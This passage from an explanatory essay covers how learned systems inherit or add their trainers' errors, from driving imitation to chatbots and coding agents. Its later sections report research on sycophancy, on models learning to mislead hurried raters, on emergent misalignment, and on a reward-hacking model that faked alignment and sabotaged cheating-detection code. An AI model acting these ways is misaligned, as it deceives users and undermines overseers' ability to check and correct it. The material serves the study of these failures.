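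*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how serious the problem can be in general. Let T be the number of decisions in a task, and ε the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator in a situation the demonstrator would normally meet. If errors had no effect on later situations, the learner would make about Tε of them. But one wrong action can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where further errors are more likely. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

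For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, independent errors would cost 1. The bound T²ε is 100, which is the cost of failing at every single step, so it rules nothing out. An informal argument from Rajaraman and colleagues gives a more useful number. Suppose the learner is completely lost from its first error onwards. The probability that this error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected cost is

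Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1) ≈ 37, summing from t = 1 to T

A learner that agrees with the demonstrator 99 percent of the time may be lost for more than a third of the trip, which lasts only 20 seconds if it makes five decisions a second. Cutting the error rate ε to 0.001 reduces the expected number of lost steps to about 4.9, but doubling the length of the trip then almost quadruples it, to about 19. The assumption that the learner never recovers from an error is pessimistic, since real drivers usually recover from small ones, but a learner that has never seen a recovery may not recover.

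Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

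The extra cost can then fall to about uTε, where ε is now the learner's error rate in situations it reaches by itself. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the 100-step trip takes about 3 extra steps. If the wrong action is to drive off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger has no advantage.

Ross and colleagues tried this in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving they added, because most of the laps were very similar. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned player often ended up pressed against obstacles, and DAgger supplied examples of getting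 out of that position, which the recordings lacked.

Roboticists still use the method. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger training raised a robot's average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and none of seven in the fourth.

DAgger reduces the error that the learner adds, but it doesn't correct the demonstrator's own bad habits. If the demonstrator would roll through a stop sign, they will answer "roll" in step 3, and each further round will teach the habit in more situations. The learner also has to make mistakes before the demonstrator can correct them, which is fine in a racing game but much harder to justify on a motorway.

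### When errors compound less, and when they compound more

A cleverer method can't always avoid the T². Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for any learner, there is some task on which its shortfall is at least of the order of |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can question the demonstrator, as in DAgger. Doubling the length of the task therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee. The bound arises because the learner can only guess in a situation it has never seen, and the proof constructs a task where guessing leads to further errors.

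Such a task is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra reached a more hopeful result by ruling out some of what makes it so bad. In the worst case, the right action may change from one step to the next, so an example from step 5 need not help if the same situation returns at step 6. Networks normally use the same weights throughout. Foster and colleagues considered learners of this sort, and assumed that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrator exactly. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, cloning with the log-probability loss then has a shortfall of about

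R log|Π| / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest score for a whole run, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear, so if a run simply succeeds or fails, a longer task is no harder to imitate. If every step earns up to one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². The choice of loss matters because the log-probabilities of the actions in a run add up to a measure of how well the policy fits the whole run. In tests on a simulated walking robot, the length of the task made no difference, and in an Atari game the learner did slightly better on longer tasks.

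The guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who varies, like the driver who rolls through 30 signs in 100. Foster and colleagues found that the T² growth can then return if every step earns points. Their result also depends on the learner matching the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time, which is realistic for words or button presses but rarely possible for steering angles.

Errors can be much worse for continuous actions such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and consistent and the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two possible machines that the learner can't tell apart from its data, with corrections that steady one and destabilise the other. Doing nothing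 would be safe for both, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. In the paper's simulation, sending no commands was worse at first but eventually beat every learned policy tested.

The proof applies to simple learners that respond to the present situation in a smooth, predictable way. Engineers can avoid the problem with action chunking, where the robot commits to several actions at a time, or with diffusion policies, which sample from more complicated distributions. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the machine is naturally unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case.

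Engineers seem to have compounding partly under control. Lazzati and colleagues say that nearly every recent large-scale effort to train robots uses action chunking, and their experiments confirm that it reduces compounding. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the amount of training data and found that compounding played a significant role only with the smallest set, 100 demonstrations. As added error shrinks, inherited error makes up a larger share of the error that remains.

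### The right action for the wrong reason

A learner can match its demonstrator almost perfectly on the recordings and still have learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Two networks learn from the same trips, one with the dashboard in view and one with it covered. Both get a low loss. On the road, the network trained with the dashboard in view brakes only when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after the car brakes, this network fails to brake for a pedestrian. The other network has to base its braking on the pedestrian, and it drives well.

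Causal confusion occurs when a learner treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as its cause. Extra information can therefore make a learner worse. To test this, de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous action in the corner of some Atari games. In Pong, the network given this information predicted new demonstrations better than the network without it, but played worse.

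The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment by other researchers in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it. But when the networks drove for themselves, the network given the path had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). A developer who compared only the prediction scores would have chosen the network that collided more.

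In an early case, Pomerleau trained the driving network ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in the direction it had trained in, but swerved from side to side in the other direction because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on its left.

Telling the causes of an action from things that merely accompany it requires changing one thing and seeing what happens. If an experimenter switches on the brake light by hand, a human driver carries on as before, which shows that the light wasn't the reason for braking. de Haan and colleagues automated a version of this test. They trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then found the right subset in one of two ways. They either let the network act using different subsets and compared the scores, or asked the demonstrator about situations where different subsets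 led to different actions. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger.

Causal confusion remains common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it and related failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". One of its examples is a car that stops and then stays stopped, because in the recordings a stationary car was usually still stationary a moment later. Asking the system for its reasons is an unreliable check. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 AI models, ten of them built for driving, on questions about cause and effect in traffic. The best answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than chance. The models that answered well also weren't reliably the ones whose driving responded sensibly to changes in the scene.

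### Who answers for which error

To tell an inherited error from an added one, an investigator has to ask what the demonstrators would have done in the same situation. If human drivers rolled through 30 of 100 stop signs and the car rolls through 31, nearly all of the car's failures to stop are inherited. If human drivers ran one red light in 1,000 and the car runs 20 in 1,000, 19 of those 20 are added.

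Inherited errors can be traced to the demonstrator and to whoever selected the data. The selector is often more responsible, because anyone can count the rolling stops in the recordings before training begins, while many demonstrators don't know they are teaching anything. A professional demonstrator who is careless about stop signs has less of an excuse. The developer can't plausibly call the copied habit a malfunction, because the loss rewards the system for reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour.

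Added errors, which the demonstrator did not make, suggest that whoever chose the method and tested the result is responsible. A demonstrator who stopped at every red light did not cause the car to run one. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the network predicted new recordings accurately, because compounding errors and causal confusion may appear only when the system acts for itself. Pomerleau described both the missing recoveries and the ditch around 1990, so a developer who skips testing the system in action today should have known the risk.

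Some accidents involve both an inherited error and an added one. Suppose a demonstrator rolls through stop signs only after glancing both ways. The forward camera records the roll but not the glance, so the network learns to roll through stop signs on any street that looks quiet. One day the car rolls into the path of a cyclist. The car copied the roll from the demonstrator, but failing to stop for the cyclist is an added error, because the demonstrator would have looked and stopped. The person who left the rolling stops in the data and the person who never tested the car with a cyclist crossing could both be at fault, and neither could fairly put all the blame on the demonstrator.

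## What evidence is there that trainers' errors are passed on?

One of the best-documented cases of a computer copying people's mistakes involves no machine learning. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reprints, describes the case. St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year, and in the 1970s a staff member, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to help choose whom to interview. He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90 to 95 percent with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

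The selectors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form had no question about race, but the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race, at a school that interviewed roughly 500. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission published its findings in February 1988, and according to Hansard (1988), the record of the British Parliament, the school accepted them.

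Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias of its own. Franglen had hoped it would remove inconsistencies between selectors, and it may well have done so by applying the same prejudice to every applicant. Because the program was written by hand, anyone who read it could have found the part that lowered women's scores. But many of the staff didn't know what it contained, and the commission criticised those who did for failing to report it. The selectors were to blame for the prejudice, and Franglen and the school for assuming that a program was good if its decisions matched the selectors'.

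Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a more famous example, but the evidence that it copied anyone's decisions is weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five anonymous sources, who said that a team began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team's 500 models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Engineers neutralised the terms they had found but couldn't be sure there were no others, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

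Dastin's report leaves open whether the models learned from recruiters' past decisions or only from who had applied. The recruiters' preferences may have passed into the tool if it learned from their decisions, but if it learned only from applications, the recruiters may have treated women fairly and the tool may have favoured people who resembled the usual applicant. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which looks like an error that didn't come from the recruiters. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, and nobody has shown that anyone missed out on a job because of it.

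### Popular misconceptions and state media

A language model that learns to predict human writing can pick up false beliefs in the same way. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. They asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version gave a true but unhelpful answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. They call an answer like the largest version's an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that is likely given the model's training text.

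The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, against 94 percent for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. This is what we would expect if models copy errors, because a larger network fits its training text more closely, including its misconceptions. To check that odd wording wasn't the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on those questions.

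The 58 percent figure makes GPT-3 look worse than it was in ordinary use, because Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to make it fail and dropped many that it consistently got right. The human figure comes from one person who answered 250 questions with internet access. According to *DISCO* (2025), Lin and colleagues later removed outdated questions, and the revised version has 791. Since the questions and answers have been public for years, a high score today may only mean that the model was trained on them.

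More recent tests use false stories from the news. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard's own audits cover a wider range of false news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28 percent for January 2026. The January audit used only ten false claims, so small changes between audits may not mean much.

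These tests provide little evidence about training, though. NPR's chatbots could search the web, and the stories were new, so a chatbot that got a story wrong may have been misled by a page it had just read.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the training itself in six linked studies. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the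 matching documents in the collection.

Waight and colleagues then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on more of this material. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news about the same events had a weaker effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, but the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

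Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries with their own languages, models gave more favourable answers about governments that controlled the media more tightly. These two findings are less direct evidence, because companies keep their training data secret and text in a language can reflect attitudes that no government put there. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

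The Chinese officials who scripted the news intended the slant, but Waight and colleagues think its effect on AI models has so far been unintentional. Although the developers didn't intend it either, they chose the data, and they can check for the slant by asking a model the same question in two languages and comparing the answers. Developers that haven't tried this since the study appeared in Nature have little excuse.

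### Bugs copied from other people's code

OpenAI tested Codex, a model it had trained on public code, by giving it unfinished programs to complete. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that when the existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when it was instructed to write correct code. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but bugs in the existing code reduced their performance more. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts this data well also tends to continue buggy code with more bugs.

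Some failures look like copied trainers' errors but have a different cause. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models solved 41 to 55 percent of one set of problems when the opening lines of code were sound, and at most 3.1 percent when those lines contained a potential bug. Usually the model continued the code without accounting for the potential bug, although it had to detect the problem and work around it to pass.

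A model might also repeat a particular bug that it saw in training. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models code from real Java programs, stopping just before a line where a programmer had made a mistake that was later fixed. They then compared what each model wrote next with the mistake and the fix. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines (149) as correct ones (151), and 44 percent of the bugs were identical to the original mistake, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o. In one case, a programmer with two shapes, p1 and p2, mistakenly used p1 twice, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

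A model could make that slip without having seen the program, for the same reason the programmer did. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this explanation from copying by using small models for which most of the code they were trained on is public. For 16,899 bugs and their fixes, they checked which version was in that code. The models wrote the bug more often than the fix even when neither was there, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But they did so most often when only the bug was there, which suggests that copying makes the problem worse. Seeing only the fix helped very little.

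Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured whether the models gave the bug or the fix a higher probability, and the result depended on the measure. A measure based on the least likely word in each line favoured the fix in 77 to 79 percent of cases, even when the model had seen only the bug. The average probability of the words favoured the bug. The test is harsh in that every item comes from a place where a human programmer made a mistake. The largest models tested are also far smaller than those programmers now use.

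Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested recent commercial coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These agents read a company's existing code before adding to it. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the researchers removed a piece of code where there had once been a security hole and asked the agent to write the missing code. The two tasks in each pair differed only in how safe similar code elsewhere in the project was. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percent lower when that code was less safe.

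The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a whole new web application next to unrelated ones. Across 96 such tasks, insecure neighbouring applications cut the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 percent on average compared with no neighbouring applications, while secure ones improved it. The agents therefore copied good practices as well as bad ones. Telling them to follow the existing style made them copy the bad ones more, and security warnings reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

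When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the security flaw 69.9 percent of the time. A second check before the code goes live would therefore catch many of these errors, and either the agent's developer or the company using it could add one. The company also has some responsibility for the original flaw, because its own programmers in effect demonstrated it to the agent. The developer knew in general that models write bad code when the code they are continuing is bad, because OpenAI had published that finding five years earlier.

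### What raters reward

Annotators who only compare a model's answers can still reward its mistakes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed thousands of people's comparisons of chatbot answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. They also found that people, and the reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes rated a well-written answer that confirmed a misconception above a correct one. Researchers call the resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear "sycophancy".

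Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. A reward model usually gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose raters choose the agreeable one of two otherwise equal answers 56 times in 100. The agreeable answer's score is then higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. The developer trains the chatbot to score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.24/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 11-fold, so a chatbot that gave the agreeable answer half the time before training would give it 92 percent of the time afterwards. Most of the strength of this bias comes from the developer's choice of β, although the bias itself came from the raters. Real training may stop well short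 of the optimum, and developers can correct the scores if they notice the problem.

A model can also learn to exploit a rater's weakness, which is different from copying the rater's opinion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After training on human-style feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on a programming test. The raters didn't want misleading answers, but they were in a hurry, and training reinforced the kinds of wrong answer that hurried people miss.

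Sycophancy was still common in late 2025. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than other people did, including in cases of deception or manipulation. Participants who talked through a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better. A developer who trains on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for the ChatGPT update it withdrew, should therefore expect more sycophancy.

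Like the annotators who each slightly preferred a confident answer, raters who favour agreeable answers or miss a mistake because they are rushed deserve little blame. The developer can catch both problems by checking their ratings against answers it knows to be right.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on one kind of error can also misbehave in unrelated ways. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent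 on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

In a comparison, the insecure code was almost the same, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The original model had therefore learned something from the situation as well as from the code, perhaps that it was the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users. Secure code did not have the effect either, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in two of the models tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

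Researchers disagree about why this happens. On one account, bad examples are evidence about the kind of author who produces them, and training on them changes how the model represents that author in every context. On the other, training changes the weights that produce insecure code, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that carries the misbehaviour. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

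Other groups have reproduced the basic effect many times. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers given by Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists further studies using bad medical advice and extreme sports recommendations, and one in which the rewards had no harmful content.

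The size of the effect is harder to establish. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as broad but uneven from question to question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared 104 combinations of model and training data and found that the usual single score tracks the overall amount of change fairly well but is a poor guide to which behaviours have changed. Two models with the same score could differ widely, for example if one had become much worse in a single respect. Most of these experiments also use training data that is almost entirely bad, which a careful company would rarely have.

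People who knowingly train a model on insecure code are at fault for the insecure code it writes. Before 2025, they could hardly have expected the model to recommend enslaving people. Now that the effect is well known, a company that fine-tunes a model on doubtful material ought to test the model on subjects other than the one it was trained for. Checking the code alone wouldn't be enough, because training on nearly the same code had harmful or harmless effects depending on what the user in the training examples had asked for.

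### Traits hidden in innocent data

Developers increasingly train one model on the output of another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent afterwards. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The student became misaligned too, even though they had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

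Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount εΔ_T. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about εJΔ_T, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the square of this difference, its weights move in the direction Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T. Comparing the two directions gives

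Δ_S · Δ_T = ε‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point, and in their experiments the trait generally did not pass between models of different families.

The effect is less dependable than the owl result suggests. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that they and others also found it in two small open models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. If this is right, retraining all the weights may be much safer. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't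 reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so the strongest results, those from the GPT models, remain unexplained.

Here the student copied a trait that no human could have seen in the data. Carefully filtering the numbers would have looked like a sensible precaution, and it would be unfair to blame the person who checked them. But whoever chose the teacher could have tested its behaviour before using its output, or used a teacher from another model family.

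### Cheating that grew into sabotage

A model trained with a flawed reward can both exploit the flaw and generalise from it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating. One trick was to make the program quit early and report success before the tests had run. The reward was meant to measure working code, but the model got the same reward for this trick. The researchers had also given the model documents describing such tricks, so it didn't have to discover them.

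After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that no reward had encouraged. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developer's aims while reasoning privately about different ones. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training with human ratings made it behave well in conversations that resembled the training, but it often still misbehaved when working as an agent.

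One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the insecure code, what the model learned depended partly on what the cheating seemed to mean. Those figures may overstate the benefit. *Knowingly Wrong* cites 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that the technique can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it in place on prompts that resemble the training data.

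The people who wrote the tests made an ordinary mistake. Programmers have known for decades that a system may exploit a badly designed score, so the test writers are responsible for the cheating if they left an obvious loophole open. The sabotage was much harder to foresee, at least until Anthropic published the result. Anthropic had also made the cheating more likely on purpose, so the experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to sabotage under realistic training, but not how often.

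## Can a learned system do better than its trainer?

A system that learns from people who make mistakes can end up better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models on Lichess games between people rated no higher than a chosen limit. The models received each game as a string of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict what came next. A model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at close to 1500, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300.

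The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that somebody picks after training. At temperature 1 the model samples its moves, and near 0 it almost always plays the likeliest one, like the learner that always took the likeliest action at stop signs. The models beat their trainers only at low temperatures, and Zhang and colleagues prove that plain sampling couldn't have done it. If k experts each supply an equal share of the examples for every situation, perfect imitation reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected score is

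J(learner) = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_k) / k

An average can't be higher than the best score in it.

### Mistakes that cancel

Playing the likeliest move amounts to holding a vote. Suppose each of five players finds the right move with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and those who miss it all choose the same wrong move. The probability that at least three are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.68

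With 25 players it rises to 0.85, and with 101 to about 0.98. If the wrong moves are scattered, the right move can win without a majority. For example, if 40 percent of players choose it and the other 60 percent split evenly between six blunders, each blunder gets only 10 percent of the vote.

In the chess experiment, most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

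A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less, and they suspect this is why. A player rated 1000 may be much like a 1500 player who sometimes blunders at random, but the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't just random blunders. They also stress that voting only removes errors and is no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond any human expert.

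*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a learned system can do better than its sources: removing their errors, relying on whichever source is good at a subject, and combining skills to do something none of the sources could do. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, diverse training data again helped.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

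Voting makes a mistake worse when most of the voters share it. Suppose the chess players are still right 60 percent of the time on average, but one position in five contains a trap. Each player finds the right move in 70 percent of ordinary positions but only 20 percent of traps, and those who miss a trap all make the same tempting move. A vote among many such players is right in nearly every ordinary position and wrong in nearly every trap. Its overall score is about 80 percent, which looks like a great improvement, but it does worse on traps than a single player, who gets one in five right.

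The same thing happens with ratings. Let each annotator's score for an answer be wrong by b + eᵢ, where b is an error all annotators share and eᵢ is the annotator's own random error, with standard deviation σ. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

If b is 1 and σ is 3, the squared error is 10 with one annotator, 2 with nine and 1.01 with 900. Hiring more annotators can never bring it below 1.

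Comparing annotators with each other doesn't reveal the shared error either, because b cancels when one rating is subtracted from another. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general result for a simple class of learners. They construct two situations in which the truth differs but each supervisor gives the same answers in both, and the best way to weight the supervisors in one is wrong in the other. Without trusted answers, a developer could not tell which situation they were in, even with unlimited data.

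A few trusted answers can reveal the annotator's bias, b. If the developer knows the correct scores of 100 answers and has one annotator rate each of them, the average difference estimates b with a standard error of 3/√100, or 0.3. The developer can then subtract this estimate from the annotator's ratings. This assumes that b is the same for all kinds of answer. If annotators overrate only medical answers, the 100 should include plenty of those. Li and Cai similarly find that the number of trusted labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation.

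### Choosing which demonstrations count

If some demonstrations are worse than others, engineers can make the bad ones count for less. In behavioural cloning, they give each recorded action a weight wᵢ and minimise

−Σᵢ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Suppose the driver rolls through 30 of 100 stop signs. If each roll has a weight of 0.1 and each full stop a weight of 1, the learned probability of rolling falls from 30 percent to 3/(3 + 70), or about 4 percent. Setting the weight of the rolls to zero filters them out.

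Somebody or something has to identify the bad demonstrations first. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, weight each demonstration by its quality and by whether the learning robot could physically carry it out, since an arm with three joints can't copy everything that an arm with seven does. They assume that each whole demonstration has a score. A raw score can be misleading, because a car that starts next to its destination scores well without showing much driving. They therefore adjust for the starting point.

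Some methods look for bad demonstrations without any such scores. Brown, Goo and colleagues point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) that these methods need most demonstrations to be expert ones, so that the bad ones stand out. If only 0.5 percent of drivers really stop at stop signs, these methods would remove the law-abiding drivers, because they are the ones who stand out.

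### Learning from rankings

People can often tell which of two attempts is better even if they couldn't do the task well themselves. T-REX, the method that Brown and colleagues propose, uses this ability in three steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A network learns to give each moment a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. It uses the same formula as a chatbot's reward model.
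3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much of this reward as possible.

If a simulated robot moves forward one metre in the worst demonstration, two in the next and four in the best, a network can learn from that ranking to reward forward movement. A robot trained on that reward can go much further than four metres. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX, which uses this method, often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The rankings in the robot tests came from the true scores, which makes the task easier than it would be in real life, but the method also worked with a good deal of noise in the rankings.

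T-REX can improve on a demonstrator's skill, but it can just as easily exaggerate a ranker's mistake, so it needs rankings that are roughly right about what matters. If a passenger ranks car journeys by how quickly they ended, the network may learn to reward speed at stop signs, and the trained car could drive through them faster than any demonstrator did.

Ranking is also tedious, so Brown, Goo and Niekum automated it in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). Their method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, then adds more and more random actions to the clone. It ranks the noisier attempts lower and passes the ranking to T-REX. This assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes performance steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that the noise assumption may fail on more complex tasks, and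 instead proposes inferring the demonstrators' different levels of expertise from mixed data.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also work out when a method of this type is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator. A sufficient condition is

J(ideal) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward at any moment, d measures how far the trained policy's behaviour is from ideal behaviour, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator falls more than 2 points short of the ideal, which is more likely with a bad demonstrator than a good one.

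D-REX works better when the demonstrator's mistakes are clumsy than when they are habitual. If the demonstrator always rolls through stop signs, the clone will too, and adding noise makes it swerve and hesitate. Rolling smoothly through stop signs is then most common in the highest-ranked attempts, so the learned reward may well favour it.

### An outside check

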